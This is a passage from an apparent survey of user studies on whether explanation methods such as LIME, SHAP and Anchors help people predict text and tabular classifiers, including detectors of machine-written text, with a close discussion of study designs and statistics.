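| GPT-3.5 text | 94.1% | 84.7% | 77.6% | 64.5% |
| Extract | 85.9% | 58.4% | – | – |

Sentences had no consistent advantage over colours for prediction, although participants rated the GPT-3.5 explanations easiest to understand on both kinds of text. GPT-3.5 was not always accurate, and in one review it changed "good premise" to "bad premise".

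Feldhus and colleagues had no condition without explanations. The model was wrong on 25% of the reviews and 47% of the articles, so a person who always gave the true class would have scored 75% and 53%. People shown heatmaps scored well above that, but they were tested on short texts chosen because a few words accounted for much of the attribution score, and these are probably easier than most.

Results for models that answer questions about images are less encouraging. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) found that heatmaps and other explanations made no significant difference to how accurately people predicted a model's answers, but seeing its real answers to 50 practice items raised accuracy from 21% to 51%. A later experiment, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020),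 found that explanations did help people predict when such a model would be wrong.

### Guessing from the highlighted words alone

Some experimenters show readers only the explanation, without the rest of the text. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, showed people three fragments from an Amazon product review or a scientific abstract and asked which class the document belonged to. The classifier had been highly confident about every document, but wrong about half of them. A guess that matched the classifier's output scored +1 if the reader was confident and +0.5 if unsure. A guess that did not match scored −1 or −0.5 on the same basis, and "no preference" scored zero.

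LIME averaged 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for random words. It still scored 0.64 on both when the classifier was wrong, so three words often led readers to the classifier's mistake. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network's layers, scored only 0.13 and 0.26 when it selected single words.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reduced each of 200 film reviews to a shuffled set of words and had two people guess the label. Guesses from five words chosen by a form of deletion matched the classifier's output 89% of the time, compared with 74% for five words chosen by gradients.

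### How highlights can give the answer away

It is hard to highlight words in the tested text without giving away the model's output. A reader who sees "superb" in green on a film review will guess "positive" without knowing anything about the classifier. According to LIME's documentation, its standard display also shows the predicted probabilities in a bar chart unless the user switches it off.

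In an extreme hypothetical case, a classifier ignores what reviews mean and predicts positive whenever a review has more than seven words. An explainer program looks up the classifier's output, then highlights a positive word if the output is positive and a negative word if the output is negative.

| Review | Length | Output | Highlight | Reader's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A superb cast is wasted on a dull script." | 9 | positive | "superb" | positive |
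| "A superb cast but a dull script." | 7 | negative | "dull" | negative |
| "The script is dull though the cast is superb throughout." | 10 | positive | "superb" | positive |
| "Dull script, superb cast." | 4 | negative | "dull" | negative |

The reader predicts all four outputs correctly, but the highlights are useless as explanations because deleting the highlighted word would not change any of the outputs. Without highlights, the reader would expect "Superb from start to finish" to be positive and "Dull from the first scene to the very last" to be negative, and would be wrong about both. The explainer could convey the output just as well by colouring "the" green for positive and red for negative.

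In the notation from the two forecasting tasks, if E is the explainer, the explanation is e = E(x, M(x)), and a guess is correct when P(x, e) = M(x). The answer, M(x), is an input to the explainer, so the explanation can reveal it to the reader. A faithful explainer might also highlight "superb", if the classifier relied on that word, and the reader's score would be the same.

Treviso and Martins ran into this problem when they trained an explainer together with a simple program that stood in for the reader. When the explainer never received the classifier's output during training, the program correctly guessed the output for 93.0% of film reviews. When the explainer always received it by the end of training, the figure rose to 99.9%, but the explainer used a much narrower range of words. They settled on a version that received the output 20% of the time and could not use very common words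 such as "the".

People reading that version guessed the model's output for 97% of film reviews, from fewer than three words on average. For one positive review, the whole explanation was "great excellent". On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the program guessed 94% of the outputs and people only 58%. The explainer was apparently passing the program signals that people couldn't read. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that training a word selector and a predictor together can let the selector encode the output in its choice of words.

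Leakage from written explanations is easier to reduce. Feldhus and colleagues replaced words such as "positivity" and "finance" in GPT-3.5's explanations with a placeholder. But GPT-3.5 had access to the output when it wrote them, and a remark that the reviewer enjoyed the film still reveals that output. Highlights can't be fixed in a similar way, because removing a highlighted word such as "superb" would remove the explanation.

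### What the design is good for

People who use highlights in practice see them beside the text, so an experiment that shows them together is realistic. González and colleagues give two other reasons for preferring this design to that of Hase and Bansal, who explained one set of texts and tested people on another. They argue that removing the highlights makes the test systematically different from the training phase, and that people can't see enough examples to learn how a model behaves, so without highlights at the test they fall back on their own beliefs. Treviso and Martins see communicating the reason for a decision to a person as the main practical goal of explaining it.

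The design isn't fully realistic, however, because people who use highlights in practice normally see the output too, so they don't need to guess it. It is better suited to finding explanations that people can't understand. If readers can't tell from the highlights which output they are meant to explain, as with the atheist's email, the highlights probably won't make sense to them when they can see the output either.

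Highlights that convey a model's output don't necessarily help people understand the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also showed people highlights from a good and a poor classifier and asked which was more reasonable. Both classifiers had given the same output, so knowing it didn't help. LIME, the best method for conveying the output, scored −0.02 on reviews and 0.03 on abstracts, about the same as guessing. González and colleagues similarly found that integrated gradients conveyed the sensible model's answers better than plain gradients did. But when people had to tell that model from a weaker one, they were right 52% of the time with integrated gradients and 85% with plain gradients.

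## Do highlights help people predict a sentiment classifier on new text?

Experiments on film reviews have found no clear benefit from highlights, although they were too small to rule out a modest one. In these experiments, people study explanations of the classifier's output for some reviews and then predict its output for others. They can't pick the answer out of the highlighted words, so they have to learn something about the classifier. The main experiment is by Hase and Bansal, who also tested tables of personal data and got better results with them.

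### Four precautions

Hase and Bansal combined four precautions that no earlier experiment had used together. Each removes one way an explanation can look more useful than it is.

They kept the explained texts apart from the tested texts so that an explanation could not reveal the answer. An experiment with tabular data shows how much this matters. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked people to predict a forest-type classifier's outputs from five measurements, such as elevation. People who had trained with SHAP scores, drawn as coloured bars, predicted 94.7% of the outputs correctly while the bars were on screen. Without the bars, they predicted 56.6% correctly, slightly less than the 58.0% scored by people who had never seen explanations.

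As a second precaution, students first made baseline predictions after studying the same examples and outputs without explanations, so that what people learn from examples alone would not be credited to a method.

Hase and Bansal also balanced the classifier's correct and incorrect outputs, so answering with each review's true sentiment would score only 50%. They made sure the output stayed the same for half of the edited texts, so always answering "no change" would score 50% too.

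Finally, students had to answer every question. If people can skip questions, a rule that rarely applies can look excellent. When Ribeiro and colleagues let students say "I don't know", students were right far more often with anchors than with LIME on the questions they chose to answer. But across all the questions, they were right on only about 30% after seeing one anchor, compared with about 41% after one LIME explanation.

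### What the students did

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Two failed a screening test, and Hase and Bansal discarded the data of a third who finished extremely quickly. Ten students took a second test with a different explanation method and dataset, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

The text classifier was a neural network that sorted short excerpts from film reviews by sentiment, and the table classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before balancing, the text classifier was right on 81% of test cases and the table classifier on 83%.

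The forward test had four phases:

1. Students studied 16 examples with the true labels and the classifier's outputs, but no explanations.
2. Without looking back at the examples, they predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new texts or records, depending on how much time they had.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new cases again, still without explanations of those cases.

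The counterfactual test had two rounds. In the first, students saw 16 or 32 examples (texts or records) with their true labels and the classifier's outputs, and predicted the output for an edited version of each. In the second, they repeated the task with explanations in view, but only for the original outputs, which they already knew.

To edit a review, a program made 10,000 copies, replacing some words in each with similar ones. It then randomly picked a copy that gave the classifier output needed for balancing, with no more than five words changed if possible. The edited reviews often read strangely, and Hase and Bansal concede that no real review would use such words. They kept these reviews because a classifier also responds to odd inputs, and they wanted to test how well people could predict all of its behaviour.

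In both tests, the effect of an explanation is the student's accuracy in the second set of predictions minus their accuracy in the first. No group made the second set without explanations, so practice could account for part of any gain.

### Five kinds of explanation

For LIME, students saw five words with their weights, the intercept, the total and the predicted output. They worked in spreadsheets, with numbers instead of colours. One review praised a film-maker who "has actually bothered to construct a real story this time". LIME gave "bothered" a weight of −0.44 and the other four words weights between −0.08 and +0.08. With an intercept of 0.58, the total was 0.14, which points to a negative output. A coloured display would have shown "bothered" in strong red but left out the intercept, so these students had more information than ordinary highlights provide.

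Anchor explanations were if-then rules of the kind described earlier. Hase and Bansal developed versions of two further methods from research on images, and added a combination:

- *Decision Boundary* shows a series of small edits that would change the classifier's output.
- *Prototype* uses a different classifier, which gives each input the class of the most similar stored example, and shows that example along with the words that matter most to the match.
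- *Composite* shows explanations from the other four methods together.

### Results on text and tables

Before seeing explanations, students predicted 62.67% of the outputs correctly on text and 70.74% on tables. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations:

| Explanation | Text: change (95% interval) | p | Tables: change (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (−8.6 to +10.6) | .834 | +11.25 (+2.4 to +20.1) | .014 |
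| Anchor | +1.71 (−7.7 to +11.1) | .704 | +5.01 (−3.6 to +13.6) | .234 |
| Prototype | +3.68 (−6.0 to +13.4) | .421 | +1.68 (−8.4 to +11.8) | .711 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 (−15.2 to +11.3) | .756 | +5.27 (−4.8 to +15.4) | .271 |
| Composite | +3.80 (−7.3 to +14.9) | .486 | +0.33 (−10.0 to +10.6) | .952 |

The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The p-value is the probability of observing a change at least this large, in either direction, if the explanation had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05.

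None of the changes on text is significant, and LIME's is the closest to zero. On tables, LIME's gain is significant, but the other four changes are not.

These figures combine the forward and counterfactual tests. Hase and Bansal also report each test separately, but only for text and tables together, so they give no figure for LIME on entirely new reviews alone. In these combined results, LIME raised accuracy by 5.70 points in the forward test (p = .197) and 5.25 points in the counterfactual test (p = .309). Most of this gain probably comes from the tables, since LIME raised accuracy by about 11 points on tables and one point on text.

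Prototype explanations raised accuracy by 9.53 points in the counterfactual test (p = .032) but lowered it by 2.64 points in the forward test (p = .566). Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input.

### What the wide intervals leave open

The interval for LIME's effect on students' accuracy with text runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 10.6. From the baseline of 62.67%, LIME could have lowered their true accuracy to about 54% or raised it to about 73%. The experiment can't exclude a five-point gain, which would be worth having, or a five-point loss, which would be a reason to stop using LIME for this purpose.

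"No significant difference" is therefore a weaker finding than "no difference". To distinguish them, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, set ten percentage points in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. If they find no significant drop in accuracy, they conclude that there is no meaningful difference only when the data also rule out a drop that large. Otherwise they call the result inconclusive.

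Under a normal approximation, a result as low as +0.99 would occur only about 3% of the time if LIME's true gain on text were ten points, and about 21% of the time if it were five. The data are therefore evidence against a large benefit, but they are inconclusive about a modest one.

Narrowing the interval to about three points either way would take roughly ten times as much data, partly because all the students working with text saw the same reviews. Using the same reviews made the comparison between methods fairer, but each extra student added less information than one with new reviews would have.

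Arora and colleagues also found no improvement in a later experiment on fake hotel reviews. They consider theirs the stronger negative result because participants could edit the training texts and see how the edits affected the model's predictions.

### High ratings, no clear gain

Students rated LIME's explanations highest of the five methods on both text and tables, with averages of 4.78 and 5.36 out of 7. Composite explanations came second on tables with 5.10, although they changed accuracy there by only a third of a percentage point.

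Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more often right about the edited text. The result for tables was almost the same. The estimated difference in accuracy between ratings of 4 and 5 was from −2.6 to +5.3 points.

Some people give higher ratings than others whatever they are rating, so Hase and Bansal repeated the analysis with each rating measured against the student's own average. On text, the difference in accuracy between an average rating and one a standard deviation higher lies between −3.9 and +12.2 points. There could therefore be a useful link between ratings and accuracy, but until someone demonstrates one, a high rating is poor evidence that an explanation helps people predict model behaviour.

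People's ratings of their own understanding may be informative only when explanations are accurate. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs, with part of each graph highlighted. Because they had built the AI's rule, they could control how much of the highlighting fell on the part that mattered. People's ratings tracked their accuracy at predicting the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct. In the group with 70% correct highlighting, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but the group's average accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing. People using highlights on a real classifier usually don't know how accurate the highlights are, so they can't tell whether their feeling of understanding is justified.

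### Did the students forget what they had learned?

Some students told Hase and Bansal that by the prediction phase it was hard to remember what they had learned. This is not surprising, since 16 five-word LIME explanations contain up to 80 weights in total.

Hase and Bansal did not measure memory, but Rawshan and colleagues have indirect evidence that it matters. They fitted models of several reasoning strategies to each person's answers. While the coloured bars were on screen, everyone who was not guessing gave answers that fitted a strategy of adding them up. Once the bars were gone, only 32–65% of people, depending on the dataset, seemed to recall scores and add them up, even though there were only five columns to remember. The rest seemed to compare a few columns with earlier cases, as people without explanations did.

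But forgetting is probably not the only reason for the weak results. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, students could see the explanations while they made their predictions, and LIME's gain was no larger than in the forward test.

### Real highlights against random ones

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that Hase and Bansal's students saw very few examples, and they ran a similar experiment with more. Each of 30 crowd workers saw 40 film reviews with highlights explaining the classifier's output, and had to predict the output for another 20 without highlights. The classifier was right on 93.5% of reviews in general, but Pruthi and colleagues selected the reviews for the experiment so that it was wrong on half.

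They divided the workers into three groups. One saw words chosen by LIME, and another saw words chosen by attention, which uses the weights that the network gives to different words when it combines them. The third group saw words chosen at random. Simulation accuracy was:

| Highlighted words | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|
| LIME | 68.0% |
| Attention | 69.0% |
| Random | 75.0% |

Workers who had seen random highlights did best, but individual workers varied so much that none of the differences is significant (p = .35 for random against LIME, .14 for random against attention, and .87 for LIME against attention). Each worker made 20 predictions, so the seven-point gap between random highlights and LIME is less than one and a half reviews per person.

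All three groups did much better than the 50% someone would score by always naming the true sentiment. Informative highlights can't be the reason, because randomly highlighted words contain no information about the classifier. The workers may have learned from the 40 outputs they saw. The reviews that misled the classifier may also have been confusing enough to mislead people in the same way.

No group studied the 40 reviews without highlights, so the experiment tests whether the choice of highlighted words matters, not whether highlights are better than none. If random highlights distract readers, people who saw plain reviews might have done better than 75%.

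Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people can't learn to predict a classifier from a few fixed examples, and that their preconceptions get in the way. The neural networks they trained as substitutes for people learned from thousands of examples, while the crowd workers had 40. That was still more than twice as many as in Hase and Bansal's forward test, yet the real highlights gave the workers no detectable advantage.

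### Is LIME's success on tables real?

The 11.25-point gain on income records could be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons across methods and kinds of data. If no explanation had any effect, the probability that at least one of ten independent comparisons would produce a p-value of .014 or lower is about 13%.

Practice is a less likely reason for the gain, because students who saw the other four explanations of income records had just as much practice and improved by only 0.3 to 5.3 points.

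Rawshan and colleagues obtained a very similar estimate with the same income dataset, reduced to five columns. After the LIME scores were removed, people who had trained with them predicted 79.7% of the outputs correctly, 11.3 points more than the 68.4% for people who had never seen explanations. The study's statistical comparison does not clearly separate the groups, but a real benefit is more plausible because two independent experiments agree closely.

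The evidence that LIME works better on tables than on text is less certain. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, its gain was about ten points larger on tables, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −3 to +23 points if the two estimates are independent. The two tests also used different tasks and different neural networks, so the data format may not be the cause.

Explanations also don't help people with every tabular dataset. The experiment on forest types found no lasting benefit from SHAP. Rawshan and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier of wine quality. People trained with the LIME scores were right 66.7% of the time once the scores were removed, compared with 61.3% for people who had never seen explanations.

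Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) also used tabular data in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*. They asked 46 people with experience in data science or machine learning to predict the output of a model that sorted homes into three price classes from five columns. Participants studied three homes with explanations, then predicted the output for two homes that the model had misclassified. They were right in 20 of 48 answers with LIME and 15 of 44 with SHAP, whereas guessing would be right a third of the time. Most participants said the explanations did not give them enough information to deal with a new case.

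Participants then saw explanations of misclassified homes and of homes close to the boundary between classes. On the same two test homes, correct answers rose to 31 of 48 with LIME and 23 of 44 with SHAP. Well-chosen examples may therefore help people predict a model's mistakes. But this experiment had no group without explanations, and participants were answering the same questions a second time, so practice may have contributed.

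### Why tables might suit LIME better

The simplest reason is that every income record has the same columns, while different reviews often use different words. A student who learns how education affects the output can use that on the next record, but a student who learns that "bothered" counts as negative can use it only on reviews that contain "bothered". This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied how often the explained features recurred while keeping everything else the same.

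Tables also give people less to remember than text does. Rawshan and colleagues varied the number of columns from one to nine, but only with simulated readers, which were computer models fitted to their human participants' answers. In the wine-quality task, when no explanations were in view, the simulated readers predicted less accurately with more columns. A text classifier may respond to thousands of words, so if the same trend held for text, readers of film reviews would be at a severe disadvantage. Rawshan and colleagues present such simulations as a source of hypotheses for experiments with people, not as a replacement for them.

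LIME's scores are also easier to apply when the effects of features add up. An experiment with 340 people in *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) supports this, although it used global explanations rather than local ones. It compared a list of weights with a set of if-then rules. Weights helped most with wine quality, where the effects of the columns were roughly linear, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. Film reviews may be more like the mushrooms, since "not" can reverse the effect of the word after it, but this is an extrapolation from two tables to text.

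For numerical columns, LIME can give a range of values as well as a score. Jalali and colleagues found that LIME users were better at predicting the output from a single column than SHAP users, who struggled to work out where the threshold lay. The ranges also caused confusion, because LIME could give different ranges for the same column in two homes of the same class. Text explanations have no ranges, since a word is either present or absent. The experiment didn't test LIME without the ranges, so it doesn't establish how much they helped.

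Preconceptions may be another difference between text and tables, because people have their own reading of a film review and may find it hard to set aside. But people bring preconceptions to tables too. Jalali and colleagues renamed their columns F1 to F5 after participants in a trial run relied on what they thought a label such as "crime rate" should mean instead of on the explanation. The income records in Hase and Bansal's experiment describe people's education and work, and students surely have expectations about those as well.

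The choice of examples may have put text at a further disadvantage. Hase and Bansal did not use LIME's procedure for choosing varied examples, partly because it doesn't apply to all the methods they compared. They acknowledge that it might have improved LIME's results in the forward test, but doubt that it is useful for text. Even a careful selection of sixteen short reviews can cover only a small part of a classifier's vocabulary.

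## Can highlights make people's predictions worse?

Highlights may make people's predictions worse. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compared LIME, SHAP and Anchors on detectors, which are classifiers that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In a small experiment, people became worse at predicting a detector's outputs after studying LIME explanations, although LIME got better ratings than the other two methods.

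Few readers know which words suggest that ChatGPT wrote a text, whereas most know which words signal a positive film review. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) cites several studies in which people were poor at recognising machine-written text, and two from 2025 that challenge this view. People with no firm ideas about the cues have more to learn from highlights than readers of film reviews do, but they are also less likely to notice a misleading highlight. A detector's verdict can affect a student's marks, so it matters how the verdict is explained. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), educators need evidence for these verdicts, and researchers have applied SHAP and LIME to detectors to find out what the verdicts are based on.

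### Three detectors

The texts were answers to questions about finance, medicine and computer science. People had written about half of them and ChatGPT the rest. Schoenegger and colleagues used 305 answers of 50 to 150 words and three detectors:

- *The ChatGPT-trained detector* is a version of RoBERTa, a neural language model, that Guo and colleagues trained on the same collection of answers. It was right on 99% of the 305 texts.
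- *The GPT-2-trained detector* starts from the same model, but Solaiman and colleagues trained it on web pages and the output of GPT-2, an older language model. It was right on 92%.
- *DetectGPT* needs no labelled examples. It makes small rewrites of a text and uses a language model to compare their probability with that of the original. The version in this experiment was right on 74%.

For a text x with rewrites z, DetectGPT calculates

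d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(z)

where p is the probability that the language model gives to a text. Rewriting tends to lower the probability of machine-written text more than that of human text, so DetectGPT predicts "machine" when d is above a threshold. The output depends on how a whole text compares with its rewrites, and a score for each word can only roughly summarise that.

### Texts paired by their explanations

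The 36 participants were students with a background in computer science, and 27 of them had never worked with explanation methods. Each participant saw one explanation method and one detector, so twelve people used each method, four for each detector. The four phases followed Hase and Bansal's forward test, with 18 study texts and 18 test texts. Participants made their first predictions in phase 2, saw explanations of the study texts in phase 3 and repeated their predictions in phase 4. They also tried to name a feature of each study text that might explain the output, and rated each explanation in phase 3.

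Schoenegger and colleagues paired each study text with a test text that had a similar explanation, so that participants could apply what they had learned. For LIME and SHAP, they compared the important words in every possible pair of texts, then picked a set of the most similar pairs that covered as many different important words as possible. For Anchors, they paired texts that had the same rule and the same output. Each method supplied six of a detector's 18 pairs, and everyone assigned to that detector saw all 18.

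The explanations were more alike in the chosen pairs than in random pairs, but still not very similar. On a scale where 1 means the same words with the same relative weights, LIME and SHAP explanations averaged 0.24 to 0.38 for the chosen pairs, depending on the detector, and 0.11 to 0.22 for random pairs.

In one pair chosen with LIME, both texts were human answers about stock options, and DetectGPT correctly labelled both "human". LIME's ten words for the study text included "options", "contract", "that" and "to", all with weights below 0.1. Participants did not see its ten words for the test text, which included "options", "weekly", "the" and "exploded". Only "options" appeared in both lists, and ChatGPT would surely also use that word in an answer about options.

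Schoenegger and colleagues balanced the "machine" and "human" outputs in the study texts, so that counting them would not help participants. They could not also balance right and wrong outputs for every detector, because the ChatGPT-trained one made only three errors on the 305 texts. A participant who was good at recognising ChatGPT's style could therefore score well without learning anything about the detector. But that skill would raise accuracy in both rounds of predictions, so it does not explain a change between them.

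### Accuracy fell after LIME

Each method's 12 users made 216 predictions before seeing explanations and 216 afterwards. Their simulation accuracy was:

| Explanation | Before | After | Change in points | Correct predictions | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | −9.7 | 160 → 139 | .006 |
| Anchors | 0.694 | 0.699 | +0.5 | 150 → 151 | 1.000 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | +2.3 | 163 → 168 | .551 |

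The fall with LIME is significant, but the two small gains are not. With LIME, accuracy fell from 0.741 to 0.644, which is 9.7 percentage points, or slightly less than two of each person's 18 answers. Schoenegger and colleagues report this as a fall of 13.12%, which is relative to 0.741.

Accuracy fell in all three LIME groups: from 0.681 to 0.569 for the GPT-2-trained detector, from 0.792 to 0.681 for DetectGPT, and from 0.750 to 0.681 for the ChatGPT-trained detector. None of these drops is statistically significant on its own, which is unsurprising with four people in each group.

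The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed between right and wrong. They give the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in either direction were equally likely. The published values imply that 38 answers in the LIME groups went from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right. If people had reversed a quarter of their answers at random, the expected numbers would be about 41 and 14, because most of their first answers were right. So LIME may have made people doubt mostly correct answers without helping them find better ones, rather than leading them to learn a false rule.

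With SHAP, people changed 20 answers from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. They changed fewer answers and were better at choosing which ones to change.

### The highest ratings went to LIME

In phase 3, participants rated their agreement with three statements about each explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5 with 3 as neutral:

| Statement | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand why the detector decided this way | 3.60 | 3.06 | 2.57 |
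| I now better understand how the detector works | 3.37 | 2.86 | 2.48 |
| This will help me predict the detector's behaviour | 3.31 | 2.84 | 2.51 |

Phase 4 tested the forecast in the last statement. LIME's users mildly agreed with it on average and then did worse, while SHAP's users mildly disagreed and then did slightly better. The contrast between ratings and results was sharpest among the four people who used LIME with the GPT-2-trained detector. They gave the highest ratings of any group on all three statements, including 4.00 for understanding why, and then did worse by 11 percentage points.

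Each participant saw only one method, so these figures do not show that people would choose LIME over SHAP if they had both. The format may account for some of the difference. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, 2024), a master's thesis on the same experiment, points out that LIME came with a bar chart, while SHAP came with a less familiar diagram in which words push the output in opposite directions. LIME's list was also shorter. Some of the Anchors rules are unlikely to have satisfied anyone. For two texts, one on alternative medicine and one on tax, the whole rule was that a text containing "and" is probably machine-written.

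Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that some participants might also have felt they were learning how human and machine writing differ, and reported this as understanding the detector.

Students in Hase and Bansal's study also rated LIME highest, though it did not clearly improve their accuracy on text. The pattern also occurs with aids other than highlights. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted one decision aid even though they performed worse with it than with another.

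### Were LIME's scores wrong?

LIME's highlights may have caused the fall by misrepresenting the detectors. Schoenegger and colleagues checked this with five automated tests, comparing each method with random scores.

The *pointing game* uses texts assembled from random sentences, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. If a detector labels such a mixture "machine", the label is probably due to the machine-written sentences, so the highest-scoring word should come from one of them. A method's result is the share of mixtures in which the highest-scoring word comes from a sentence that matches the label. For Anchors, it is the average share of the rule's words that come from matching sentences. LIME got 0.546, slightly but not significantly below the 0.565 for random scores, and SHAP got 0.692. However, the mixtures are incoherent because their sentences are unrelated, and a detector's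 label may depend on that incoherence instead of on any one sentence.

The *rerun test* runs each explanation method five times on the same text and measures how well the scores agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. LIME got 0.136, so a reader who ran it again would often see different words highlighted. SHAP got 0.695 overall and 1 for two of the detectors. It scored below 1 only on DetectGPT, whose own output varies from run to run.

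A third test replaces one word with a passage from a language model, keeps only the copies on which the detector's output is unchanged, and checks whether the scores for the rest of the text stay similar. A fourth test cuts off the end of a text and has a language model write new endings until the detector's output changes. Since the new ending caused the change, it should score higher than the old ending did and higher than the shared beginning.

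The fifth test, *token removal*, resembles Nguyen's deletion tests, but it masks the words and measures how quickly the detector's accuracy falls on texts it originally got right.

| Test | Random scores | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.692 |
| Agreement between reruns | −0.167 | 0.136 | 0.160 | 0.695 |
| Agreement after a small edit | −0.139 | 0.394 | 0.210 | 0.596 |
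| New ending scores above old ending | 0.486 | 0.598 | 0.512 | 0.799 |
| New ending scores above shared beginning | 0.498 | 0.587 | 0.289 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy lost after masking ten words, in points | 51.2 | 46.9 | 28.3 | 50.4 |

LIME did comparatively well on token removal. With fewer than ten words masked, masking the words LIME picked lowered accuracy slightly faster than masking the words SHAP picked. At ten words, SHAP's picks lowered accuracy more than LIME's, but masking ten random words lowered it just as much. In texts this short, losing any ten words may be enough to make a detector less accurate. Anchors did worst, but it selects words that are enough to keep the output the same, not those whose removal would change it most.

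LIME was unstable partly because of how Schoenegger and colleagues ran it. To match SHAP's running time, they used 1,000 altered copies of each text instead of the default 5,000, and only 500 for DetectGPT. Nguyen's readers had also done worse with 500 copies than with 5,000, so LIME might have done less harm here with more copies.

The results for individual detectors don't fit the plausible explanation that unfaithful scores caused the fall in accuracy. In the pointing game, LIME did significantly worse than random scores on the GPT-2-trained detector (0.402 against 0.484). On DetectGPT, it did better than random scores (0.631 against 0.577) and almost as well as SHAP (0.635). Yet people's accuracy fell by the same 11 points for both detectors. SHAP also did much better in most of the tests, but its users' accuracy did not improve significantly.

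### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The finding rests on 12 people in one experiment. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) warn in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* that small samples can detect only large effects, so effects that reach significance tend to be overestimated. Even if LIME does harm predictions on this task, the true fall is probably smaller than 9.7 points.

As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, no group made both rounds of predictions without explanations. Participants may have become tired, or may have changed their answers only because they were asked the same question twice. The SHAP and Anchors groups can partly serve as a comparison, because they did the same amount of work and their accuracy did not fall. But the changes have to be compared directly. As Makin and Orban de Xivry explain, a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in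 another do not show that the two changes differ. The change with LIME was 12 points worse than with SHAP, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 21 points if every answer is treated as independent.

The answers are probably not independent. A person who misreads the bar chart may get several answers wrong for the same reason, so 18 answers from one person provide less information than 18 answers from different people. The paper's appendix describes a McNemar's test with no adjustment for this, and the published p-values match a test that treats all 216 pairs of answers as independent.

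Adjusting for clustering can change a p-value substantially. *Adjustment to the McNemar's Test for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data* (McCarthy, 2007) compares two kinds of medical scan on 51 glands from 21 patients. The unadjusted McNemar's test gives p = .034, but two methods that account for several glands coming from the same patient give .090 and .128.

If the changes in one person's answers were even slightly correlated, at about 0.05, the p-value for LIME would rise from .006 to roughly .05, the usual threshold for significance, and the interval for the comparison with SHAP would reach zero. The actual correlation could be higher or lower, and calculating it would require each participant's answers.

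The result is therefore suggestive evidence that LIME made predictions worse, and somewhat stronger evidence that people did worse with LIME than with SHAP. It does not support the idea that either kind of highlight substantially improves predictions on this task. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against building these combinations of detectors and explanations into systems for untrained users, but still see them as useful for exploring a model or dataset.

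No other experiment has repeated the test, but a related one also found little benefit from SHAP on detectors. In *ExaGPT*, Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) showed four annotators a detector's output with its supporting evidence and asked whether the output was correct. Half of the outputs were correct. The annotators were right 47.9% of the time with SHAP scores for a RoBERTa detector, about the same as guessing, and 61.5% of the time with a detector that displayed similar passages from known human and machine texts. Each figure comes from only 96 judgements, so the gap between them is uncertain too. Spotting a detector's errors is also a different task from predicting its output, although someone who understood the detector should be able to do both.

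### Too few words or the wrong words?

Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the number of words shown explains part of the difference between LIME and SHAP. LIME showed only the ten words it rated most influential, between 7% and 20% of each text, while SHAP scored every word. If a detector responds to small signs spread across the text, a list of ten words may make a few of those signs look decisive.

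An experiment on film reviews shows that very short selections can be no more helpful than random words, even when longer ones help. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, trained a model to select a fixed share of each review's words and classify the review from them. Crowd workers saw only those words, or the same number of random ones, and guessed the label. With 10% of the words, their accuracy was 61% for the model's selection and 63% for random words. With 50%, they recognised 78% of the negative reviews from the model's selection and 63% from random words. But the students predicting the detectors, unlike these workers, always had the full text.

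An experiment would have to vary the length of the display and the quality of the scores independently to separate their effects. One group would see LIME's scores for its top ten words, another would see LIME's scores for every word, and two more would see SHAP's scores at the same two lengths. All four would get the same kind of chart. For the ten-word LIME display, researchers would have to fit LIME to every word and then hide all but the top ten, because fitting it to only ten words changes the scores.

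If short displays are the problem, accuracy should fall with ten words from either method but not with full displays. If bad scores are the problem, accuracy should fall with LIME at both lengths. A fifth group would make both rounds of predictions without explanations, to measure the effect of repeating the task. A sixth would see random scores. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes Lai and Tan's use of this control for fake-review detection.

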